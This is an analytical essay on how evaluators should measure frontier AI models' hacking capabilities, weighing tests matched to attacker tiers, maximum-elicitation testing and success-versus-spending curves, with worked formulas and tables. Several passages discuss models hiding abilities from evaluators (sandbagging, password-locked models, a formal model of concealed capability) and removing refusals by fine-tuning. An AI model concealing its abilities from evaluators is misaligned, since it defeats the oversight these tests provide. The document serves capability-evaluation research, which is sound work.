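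**Evaluators can convert an attacker's money into a token budget and a number of attempts.** An attacker who has budget *B*, spends a share *a* of it on the model, and pays *c* per run can afford *n* = *aB*/*c* runs. The same money can buy a few long runs or many short ones, so evaluators should try several splits and report the best.

**The attacker's staff and time set the limit on scaffold work.** Evaluators multiply the number of people the attacker can spare by the days each would work. They may spend that many person-days building the scaffold and fixing what goes wrong in practice runs. They then freeze the scaffold and score the model on tasks they didn't practise on.

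The attacker's access to the model determines whether evaluators fine-tune it. They fine-tune the model and remove its refusals only when testing for attackers who would have its weights. When testing for attackers with a paid account, they leave the safeguards on unless a working way around them is already public.

**Tolerance of detection becomes a number of permitted retries.** Suppose each attempt on a live target carries a chance *d* that defenders notice and shut the attacker out, and the attacker will accept a total chance *D* of that happening. The number of attempts *r* is then the largest whole number for which

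1 − (1 − *d*)^*r* ≤ *D*

**Testers represent an attacker's skill through the help a human operator gives the model during the run.** To simulate a novice, the operator types the goal in plain language and restarts the program if it hangs. To simulate an expert, the operator may correct the model, choose between its plans or take over a step.

The table applies these steps to a closed model and three attackers. The first row comes from RAND's scale and the European Commission's code of practice. Every figure and setting in the rows marked "illustration" is an assumption or follows from one. These rows use AISI's average of $10 for a run limited to 50 million tokens, a month of 20 working days, and an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

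| Setting | Lone low-skilled criminal | The EU code's ten-person team | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, time and money | One person, several days, up to $1,000 (OC1) | Ten professionals, several months, up to EUR 1 million | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million (OC4) |
| Spending on the model (illustration) | $500 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Runs this buys (illustration) | 50 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
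| Scaffold work (illustration) | One day setting up an off-the-shelf agent | 120 person-days: two people for three months | 2,400 person-days: 20 people for six months |
| Access (illustration) | Paid account, safeguards on, no fine-tuning | Paid accounts, known ways round the safeguards, no fine-tuning | Stolen weights, fine-tuning, no safeguards |
| Chance of detection per attempt (illustration) | 20% | 10% | 2% |
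| Total chance of detection accepted (illustration) | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| Attempts per live target (illustration) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Human help (illustration) | States the goal, restarts hung programs | An experienced hacker may correct the model ten times per run | Experts run the operation and hand the model single steps |

The criminal's 50 runs cover five targets at ten attempts each. The ten-person team can pay for 10,000 runs but can risk only six on any one live target. It would use most of the rest offline, where nobody notices a failure, to search copies of the target's software for flaws or rehearse on a replica of its network. Evaluators therefore have to mark each task as live or offline and apply the retry limit only to live ones.

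More capable attackers can have more of one resource and less of another. The state service can afford 2,000 times as many runs as the criminal but gets only two live attempts, compared with the criminal's ten. If, again as an illustration, the model succeeded in 30% of independent attempts for all three attackers, the criminal would get into a given target 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10), the ten-person team 88% and the state service 51%. To match the criminal's 97% in two attempts, the state service would need a success rate of about 83% per attempt. Its better scaffold and expert operators might provide that, but only a test under its own conditions would show whether they do.

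Two of the settings are hard to apply in practice. Most cyber ranges have no defenders, so evaluators have to estimate the chance of detection, perhaps by counting the actions that would have set off an alarm. The other setting, 2,400 person-days, would occupy 120 evaluators for all of the EU code's four-week minimum, and no evaluation team is likely to do that for one model. For a state attacker, then, tier-matched testing means doing as much as possible and reporting that the real attacker could do more.

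### Novices, experts and uplift

For the lone criminal, even a perfectly matched autonomous run doesn't measure uplift, because it measures only how often the model succeeds once it is running against a target. Evaluators would also need to know how many novices could get it running, and how many would have succeeded without it. For example, if 60% of novices can get the model running, it then succeeds 90% of the time, and 2% of novices would have succeeded without it, the uplift is 52 percentage points (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.02).

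Studies with human participants can supply the rest. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial behind RAND's 2025 chatbot results, in which half of 157 participants were given AI tools. On the easiest of three attack chains, access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, though the study's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. An autonomous run can't measure this, since a model doesn't need encouragement to start. Half of the participants with AI also met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or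 more follow-ups. Evaluators remove this obstacle when they switch the safeguards off.

Such trials are slow. This one ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published it in May. A month later, Sperisen and colleagues published agent results that made it out of date. A human trial adds less when an agent succeeds nearly every time on plain instructions from someone without hacking knowledge, because the main open question is then whether novices can install the agent. Trials are most useful when the model sometimes gets stuck and the outcome depends on whether the person can get it unstuck.

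A model can't raise a skilled group's chance of success by much, because that chance is already high. The hypothetical state team, for example, went only from 90% to 95%. It is still more dangerous than a novice, partly because it can reach targets where one success does far more damage. A model may also let the team attack more often, which a success rate doesn't measure. If the team ran 10 operations a year without the model and 30 with it (also hypothetical numbers), its successes would rise from 9 a year to 28.5. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly distinguishes enabling people who couldn't attack before from accelerating those who could.

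The evidence on whether AI helps skilled or unskilled attackers more is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the results of a hacking competition with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained the most from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, humans oversaw the agents, and the AI teams had registered separately. Because teams weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, those using agents may have differed in other ways too. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber risk covering attackers from amateurs to states, and found no consistent tendency for AI to help either the weak or the strong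 more. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that either group gains more. For skilled groups, they should measure time and cost per operation as well as success, as Google DeepMind's framework recommends.

### Guesswork, shared tools and changing means

Critics of tier matching can fairly say that nobody knows what resources attackers have. The published figures are consistent with each other. Just Security puts the operations of top criminal groups and state hackers at roughly tens of experienced people, several months and at least $1 million, just above the team described in the EU code. But these figures may all derive from RAND's scale, in which case their agreement proves little. When Murray and colleagues surveyed nine security experts, their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or of attempts per year, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities.

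A rough guess at an attacker's budget will often be good enough. If performance rises with the logarithm of computing, a budget that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the score about half as much as a tenfold change would (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48). For example, if a tenfold change were worth 20 points, the error would be about ten. That could still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, so evaluators should test a budget somewhat above their best guess. Mistakes about access are more serious, because an attacker either has the model's weights or doesn't.

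Another objection is that attackers at every level use much the same tools. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes attackers who built a custom scaffold around Claude Code, mostly from commercial or open-source parts. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model exploit another model's earlier progress on a target, which saved it time and money. This objection is largely right about scaffolds, and testing a "novice" with only a bare command-line loop would be indefensible when a much better agent is free to download. Defenders of tier matching can answer by giving every tier the best public tools and varying only what attackers add themselves. Tiers would still differ in money, access, retries and human skill, but even the lowest would need a much stronger scaffold than the attacker's own abilities would suggest.

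A tier's means also change after release, because scaffolds improve and prices fall even when the weights stay the same. Suppose the price of a run halved every year. After three years, the lone criminal's $500 would buy 400 runs instead of 50. The developer of a closed model can put an expiry date on the result, test again and tighten access if necessary. A developer that publishes the weights would have to guess at the outset what each attacker might have several years later. Those guesses would be much less reliable, which seriously weakens the case for tier matching for open weights.

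### The convenient attacker

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer that wants to release a model can choose a weak attacker, test with a small budget, and truthfully report that the attacker failed. Vague wording in safety policies makes this easy. Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve developers and found only one cyber threshold that specified the attacker's education, time and money together. That threshold, from Magic, describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them.

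Microsoft's policy goes further than most by tying the resources used for elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 75% on this point and called for more detail on the resources Microsoft assumes attackers have. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether those assumptions are realistic or chosen for convenience.

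A mismatch can also arise without any intent to deceive. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection ran its hacking tests with the public version of its own scaffold, which it had not tuned for security work. That is a reasonable stand-in for a novice, who would probably use the scaffold as it comes, but not for a syndicate, which would tune it. In the report, a "Limited" cyber rating means no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, a claim about attackers of every kind. Tests with an untuned scaffold can support that claim only for attackers who wouldn't tune it.

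Part of the answer is to decide before testing which attacker to match. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds at the design stage, so that nobody argues about them after seeing the results. Zhang compares the idea to the analysis plans that medical researchers register before a trial. Choosing the attacker in advance prevents a developer from switching to another after a bad result, but the developer could still choose a weak one at the start. To prevent that, someone other than the developer has to set the attacker tiers and require a result for each.

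Supporters of tier matching can also point out that developers who test at the maximum make a convenient choice of their own when they decide what counts as their best effort. Critics can dispute a specification like "We allowed $500, ten attempts and no fine-tuning" more easily than a claim like "We used strong elicitation." But this works only if developers publish the specification, and their disclosure so far has been patchy. The case for tier matching is therefore strongest when a regulator or an outside evaluator defines the attackers. It is much weaker for a company's own release decision, where even the EU code lets the company write the risk scenarios.

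## The case for always testing at maximum elicitation

In maximum-elicitation testing, evaluators use the strongest scaffold, training and expert work they can manage, regardless of which attacker they are concerned about. A developer therefore can't get a dangerous model through testing by assuming a weak attacker.

The two organisations closest to this view both qualify it. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tells evaluators, "Ideally, perform as much elicitation as possible." It recommends giving the model the best available scaffold and, if there are several versions of the model or scaffold, using whichever scores highest. But METR says the score should reflect what people could plausibly get out of the model later, which need not include every conceivable improvement. It also wrote the guidelines mainly for tests of general autonomy and described them as reasoned guesses.

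METR gives three reasons for not testing a model as is. Thieves or staff could fine-tune it, as could anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Even if the weights are secure, many users will try different prompts and tools, and it's hard to put a limit on what they might find. Finally, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

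AISI, working with Irregular, reached a similar position through experiments. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't do them. AISI concluded that policymakers and developers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets".

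### Why a missed danger counts for more

Evaluators have a few weeks to test a model, while attackers can keep working with it for as long as it stays in use and adopt any method invented in the meantime. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered after release may reveal that the developer's safeguards were too weak. By then, the developer can't tighten access to weights that it has published or that a state agency has stolen.

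Keeping the weights secure may not help for long, because other developers publish models that are nearly as good. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So a thorough test of a closed model is also a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to do about half a year later, with fine-tuning and without safeguards. This may not hold for the newest models, since AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

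A simple calculation shows how unequal costs should affect a release decision. Suppose a missed danger costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the developer thinks the model is dangerous with probability *p*. Releasing it freely costs *pM* on average and restricting it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so restriction is the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 5% (1/21). OpenAI showed similar caution when it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls for GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

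By itself, this only supports cautious decisions, and a developer could be cautious by testing lightly and restricting everything. Effort matters because a negative result lowers *p* more when the test is thorough. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If it fails the tasks in a light test that would expose 40% of dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 20% (0.18/0.88). If it fails them in a thorough test that would expose 95%, the chance falls to about 2% (0.015/0.715). Only the thorough test gets the model under the 5% line, so a developer that wants to release a model without restrictions has a good reason to test it thoroughly.

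A false alarm needn't do much harm. METR (2024) suggests very conservative thresholds for a first evaluation in an example protocol that accompanies its guidelines, because developers can pause and gather more evidence. When a model crosses a threshold, the right response will often be to run better tests rather than take burdensome precautions against a risk that might not exist.

The answer depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 17% (1/6).

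### What success and failure settle

Number the attacker tiers from weakest to strongest, and suppose that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. For any task there is then a weakest tier, *w*, that can get the model to do it, unless no tier can. If the model succeeds with tier *k*'s level of effort, *w* ≤ *k*. If it fails, *w* > *k*. How much evaluators learn depends on where they test:

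| Effort used | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier's | Every tier can do it | This clears only the lowest tier |
| Highest tier's | The highest tier can do it, but lower tiers remain undecided | This clears every tier |

Evaluators who expect a failure should therefore start at the highest effort, where one failure settles the question for every level, and those who expect a success should start at the lowest. If they have no expectation and every test costs the same, they should start in the middle. RAND's five levels leave six possible answers, because the weakest capable tier could be any of the five or none, and evaluators who halve the range with each test need at most three tests.

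But high-effort tests cost far more, and this changes the order. Say a low-effort test costs *c*_low and a high-effort one *c*_high. The model succeeds at low effort with probability *a*, and fails even at high effort with probability *b*. Evaluators who start low spend *c*_low + (1 − *a*)*c*_high on average, because an early success makes the expensive test unnecessary. Those who start high spend *c*_high + (1 − *b*)*c*_low. Starting low is cheaper when

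*a* / *b* > *c*_low / *c*_high

If the cheap test costs $1,000 and the maximum-elicitation test costs $100,000, evaluators should run the cheap test first as long as the model's chance of succeeding on it is more than a hundredth of its chance of failing the expensive one. Even if they are 90% sure that the model will fail the expensive test, a 1% chance of success on the cheap test is enough to justify running it first.

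The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence. Developers can compare a new model with older ones, then test for abilities that would remove an attacker's bottlenecks, and then simulate large parts of an attack. Stopping early is risky because a low score on a low-effort test can't rule out danger unless the model fails by a very wide margin, although a high score is cause for concern at every tier. OpenAI's procedure has this weakness, since low automated scores can end the testing.

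The argument also depends on a clear definition of failure. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 30 failed attempts, it could still be almost 10%. Under METR's protocol, evaluators repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it.

Attackers can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest, either. In the previous section's example, the state service could risk only two attempts on a live target, while the lone criminal could risk ten. Large numbers of attackers can also make up for a lack of skill. If 10,000 amateurs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about ten will succeed, but a test with a few dozen attempts would probably record no successes.

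More effort can lower a score. When METR (2024) ran several agents on the same version of GPT-4, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. Evaluators can deal with this by also running the simple setups and reporting the best result.

A more serious problem is that a model that fails on its own might still succeed if a skilled attacker helps it past a hard step. The same problem applies to the expert half of Microsoft's Critical threshold.

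### Arguing that a model can't do something

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build a formal argument on such failures, and it shows how much such an argument depends on elicitation. It adapted the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template covered inability, the claim that a model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards.

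The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One supporting claim is that it can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. As evidence, the developer shows that the model scored below the apprentice level on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. The developer must also show that the evaluators didn't under-elicit the model, because if they did, the low scores don't support either claim.

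Goemans and colleagues thought limited elicitation might be enough for scenarios with unsophisticated attackers. They also recommended testing at least the "easiest" scenarios, because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. These recommendations are hard to combine. If evaluators test the easiest scenario with only a beginner's level of effort and the model fails, that rules out the risk from beginners but not from a team with a better scaffold. To conclude that harder scenarios are also unlikely to be a serious concern, the developer needs the model to fail the easiest one at high effort. On this point, the template supports maximum-elicitation testing more than Goemans and colleagues seem to have intended.

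Developers of leading models can no longer use the template's example, because AISI reports that those models frequently complete apprentice-level tasks. The example could still work for a small model, or with a higher threshold.

### When to stop

Evaluators can't try every way of improving a model's performance, so they need a rule for when to stop. METR's guidelines sort failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse the task or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long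 one.

Evaluators work on these failures using a set of practice tasks. They can stop once they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type, or with the five biggest causes if new types keep appearing. If a spurious failure then turns up in the real test, they fix it and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success saves a lot of work, but METR acknowledges that this can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly label a failure spurious. A run that stopped because of a bug might also have hit a real obstacle later.

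Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators continue elicitation until they see no spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. But a plateau in scores can be misleading. An international joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), found clear diminishing returns for two models and concluded that a budget of 5 million tokens offered almost no additional benefit. AISI and Irregular, testing different models with a tool that compressed the earlier history, found gains at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Evaluators should therefore try a different method when scores stop rising, before they end the test.

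AISI and Irregular also suggest looking for the budget with the lowest expected cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This helps evaluators avoid waste, but the budget it selects can be far too small to show the model's full ability. Suppose $2 runs succeed 20% of the time and $10 runs succeed 50% of the time. Each success costs $10 with the $2 runs and $20 with the $10 runs. Evaluators who chose the $2 runs for their lower cost per success would measure a 20% success rate, although the model can reach 50% with the larger budget.

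As a basic check, METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to be able to "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Ideally, a second team tries. METR also suggests practising on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators can't recover an ability they know is there, they shouldn't put much trust in their failure to find one in another model.

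### Margins and disclosure

Even a good stopping rule covers only the methods that exist on the day of the test. Evaluators can add a safety margin for later improvements and clear the model only if

measured score + statistical error + expected later gains < threshold

It is hard to estimate how much further elicitation would raise a model's score. In METR's 2024 experiments, OpenAI's further training had raised GPT-4's success rate by 26 points, to 30%, give or take six. METR's work on prompts, tools and computing added another eight points, which wasn't statistically significant. If the threshold were 50% and a model scored 36%, adding a margin of eight points would clear it at 44%, while adding 26 would put it over at 62%. The tasks were mostly general computer work and question answering, with only two hacking puzzles, so neither figure is a good guide to how much elicitation would improve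 a model's hacking now.

Evaluators can also leave a safety margin by testing easier tasks than the dangerous one. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, recommends tasks that a model would have to master before the dangerous one. The developer must show that the model "robustly" can't do them, even with the kind of effort an attacker who has the weights and code might make. The developer then repeats the evaluation at least every six months, because elicitation methods improve.

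None of this proves that evaluators reached the ceiling, so they also have to disclose the resources they used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim without this information is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". AISI and Irregular want evaluators to report limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. For The Last Ones, AISI plotted progress against tokens used and gave the number of runs behind each line. Mythos Preview and two other models had ten runs each up to 100 million tokens, while three others had 15 runs up to 10 million but only five up to 100 million. Evaluators who say they used maximum effort should also report how many days their specialists worked, which AISI and Irregular's list doesn't include.

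Testing every model at maximum elicitation should make models easier to compare, since readers can't rank two models if one developer simulates a novice attacker and another simulates a crime syndicate. However, one team's best effort may be much better than another's. AISI keeps the results in its trend line comparable by fixing the token budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". Teams testing at the maximum could also each test the same reference model, which METR already recommends as a check on the procedure. Differences in that model's score would show how much of the gap between two reports comes from the evaluators.

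### How well the view stands up

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. That seems right, but the paper also notes that for misuse, only the abilities that humans can elicit matter. Evaluators may therefore only need to outperform the attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls a team that can do this a "bounding adversary", and gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. A state operation at RAND's OC4 level also has 100 people, but it lasts a year. If the contractors worked for the EU code's minimum of four weeks, they would put in only about a twelfth of that operation's effort.

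Redwood Research also doubts that a developer could assemble testers at least as capable as "the entirety of the ML research community", whose methods keep improving. It recommends retesting as those methods improve, which works only while the developer controls the weights.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows, in a formal model, that an AI hiding an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, and that stronger elicitation may not expose the hidden ability, though changing the evaluator might. The paper also predicts that adding noise to the AI's weights should bring back the hidden answers.

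Evaluators will usually run out of expert time first. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* objected when a 2025 draft of the EU code asked companies to elicit "the upper limit" of a model's capabilities. Companies would have had to do this for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for manipulation and for loss of control. The draft suggested that 20 working days would be enough for most of this work. Google DeepMind's paper likewise calls using more effort than an attacker would "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort".

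METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, which is cheap compared with training a leading model, though the protocol covers only risks from autonomous systems. Computing is probably affordable too. METR would budget for each attempt at least twice what a human would cost for the same task. The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours, so at an assumed $100 an hour, each attempt would get at least $4,000, more than 60 times the cost of AISI's most expensive 50-million-token run. Ten attempts at $4,000 each would cost only $40,000. Specialists are harder to find, so evaluators should save them for models that fail cheap tests, but not by a wide margin.

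Warnings also become less useful when every new model triggers them. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both of the cyber ranges that AISI was then using. Harder tests help for a while. In Irregular's suite of unknown flaws in real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of medium challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the suite could still distinguish the two models. But harder tasks don't show which attackers could get the same results. Once a model has crossed the highest threshold in a developer's policy, another success at maximum effort is unlikely to change the decision. The developer then needs to know who else could repeat that success and how much it would cost them.

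Maximum-elicitation testing can't answer that, and a result that took specialists a month probably overstates what a novice could do. Supporters of maximum testing can follow a success with tests at lower tiers, but then they are doing tier-matched testing too. Their better reply is that expert methods spread, as the change between RAND's two studies suggests. A success at maximum effort may therefore give defenders early warning even when novices can't yet repeat it.

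Elicitation may itself help attackers. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that evaluators either miss abilities and create false confidence or do "public competitive elicitation & amplification work". Evaluators can reduce the risk of helping attackers by publishing scores and spending while keeping their best scaffolds private, although other teams then can't check the results as easily. The tests can also harm outsiders directly, as in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms.

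## Reporting results across a range of spending

Evaluators could measure success at many budgets and publish all the results, which would show who else could repeat a result and at what cost. Readers could then look up what $50 buys if they are worried about amateurs, or what $50,000 buys if they are worried about a crime syndicate. Nobody would have to pick an attacker before the test, so a developer would have less opportunity to pick a convenient one.

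In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI argue that evaluators should report ability as a function of inference compute, the computing a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. The high end of the curve helps evaluators judge what well-resourced attackers could do, and the low end helps them judge how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

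### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the result of a hacking test. According to AISI, many models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and couldn't plan far ahead. AISI and Irregular then checked whether this was still true. Each ran a selection of its own private tasks on leading models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and reading what comes back. Both gave the models a way to compress their earlier history.

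Older and newer models both did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when they used between 10 and 50 million tokens. Runs stayed cheap for both AISI and Irregular. AISI paid about $10 per run on average, while Irregular's average cost was under $1 for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few.

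AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

*s*(*t*) ≈ *s*(*t*₀) + *b* × log₂(*t*/*t*₀)

Here *s*(*t*) is the success rate with a budget of *t* tokens, *t*₀ is some smaller budget, and *b* is the gain per doubling. AISI's hypothetical model goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens in total, or roughly $130 a run at AISI's average price. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

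AISI acknowledges limits to the experiment. It covered only hacking tasks, and METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks may not benefit from larger budgets in the same way. AISI also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the model's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run. There were enough runs to show that larger budgets help but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves and any plateaus could shift with more data.

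McFadyen and colleagues had more data. They used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, ten models released over about a year, and five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each task. All ten models were still improving at the limit. Their test for this compares the success rate at the limit with the rate at half the limit:

*g* = (*s*(limit) − *s*(limit/2)) / log₁₀(2)

A model counts as still improving if *g* is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low, since each model has 355 runs (71 tasks with five runs each) and two first successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. So the result shows that none of the ten models had a completely flat curve, but some may have had very little left to gain.

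Newer models mostly did better because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On the hacking tasks, they also used fewer output tokens. Much of the progress shows up late in long runs, so an evaluator who keeps the budget small will tend to miss more of it with each generation.

A fixed token budget is still useful for comparing models, and AISI uses one of 2.5 million tokens for its trend line. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can reliably complete. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

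A small budget may also be enough to rank models. When AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each open model matched the same closed models at 50 million tokens as at 2.5 million. So evaluators may not need the full curve to tell how far one model trails another, but they do need it to tell what $1,000 would achieve.

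### Getting a curve from one set of runs

Evaluators don't need a separate test for every budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded the number of tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at budget *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (runs that succeeded within *t* tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose evaluators make ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and three succeed, after 12, 35 and 80 million tokens. The curve of success rate against tokens used starts at zero and rises to 10%, 20% and 30% at those points. Because the same runs supply every point, the curve costs no more than a test at its highest budget. Evaluators who already test at the maximum need only keep better records, but those who meant to simulate an amateur would have to spend much more.

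The low end of the curve may be slightly wrong, because a model told it has only 2 million tokens might work differently from one told it has 100 million. The model with less might skip a slow search and try the obvious attack first. A few runs actually capped at 2 million tokens would show whether this matters.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, on five other benchmarks, none of them about hacking. At the highest budget, splitting the tokens between ten runs raised the success rate on difficult exam questions from about 42% to 61%. On tasks in a computer terminal, which are closer to hacking, the success rate rose only from about 66% to 72%, and splitting helped only somewhere above 5 million tokens in total. Newer models gained less from splitting, and sometimes nothing. An attacker with a recent model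 and a long task may therefore do better with a few long attempts than with many short ones.

### What one success costs

Irregular prefers to summarise such results by the expected cost per success. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from Irregular's own challenges. In one, the model has to exploit a program that uses encryption incorrectly, and in the other, it has to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. The last two columns follow from Irregular's figures if attempts are independent.

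| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success | Chance of a success for $50 | Chance of a success for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 | 20% | 99% |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 | 4% | 64% |

For the encryption challenge, $50 buys 13 runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.983^13, or 20%. With $1,000, the attacker can afford 262 runs, and the chance rises to 99%. Ranking the two challenges by success rate alone puts them in the wrong order for an attacker who can retry freely. The network challenge has the higher rate, but each run costs ten times as much, partly because Irregular allowed 1,000 steps per run instead of 100.

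Irregular thinks that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved. That seems right for the first, but an amateur with $1,000 would still fail the second about one time in three.

The expected cost is only an average. An attacker who spends exactly $224 on the encryption challenge has a 63% chance of success, and needs about $670 for a 95% chance. The estimate can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% rate. If that is its source, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Evaluators should publish the number of runs and successes along with the expected cost.

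If a model never solves a challenge, evaluators can't calculate the expected cost of a solution, but they can work out a minimum. If many independent runs all fail, the true success rate is below about three divided by the number of runs, at 95% confidence. The expected cost is then at least a third of what they spent. After $10,000 of failures it is at least about $3,300, while after $2 of failures it could be under a dollar. Irregular uses the same two amounts to argue that evaluators should report how much they spent before giving up, including spending on tools or human help for the model.

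Averages across several challenges need more care, because a newer model that solves harder, more expensive challenges can have a higher average cost per success than its predecessor even if it is cheaper on every challenge the older model could solve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher, which doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model was less efficient. AISI avoided this problem when it compared open and closed models by looking only at tasks that both models solved every time.

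### Why the cost falls and then rises

Evaluators can reduce the expected cost of a success by choosing when to abandon a run. With a very low spending limit, almost every run fails, so the cost per success is high. As the limit rises, more runs succeed and the cost per success drops. Eventually most of the runs that were going to succeed have done so. Those still going have often made a fatal mistake, followed a useless idea, or met a problem the model can't solve on any budget, so extending them mostly adds cost. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on difficult challenges from both of their collections.

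The table shows the effect for 100 invented runs of one task. One run succeeds after $0.50 of spending, another 19 after $3, ten more after $7.50, and five more after $30. The other 65 never succeed.

| Limit per run | Runs that succeed | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $99.50 | $99.50 |
| $5 | 20 | $457.50 | $22.88 |
| $10 | 30 | $832.50 | $27.75 |
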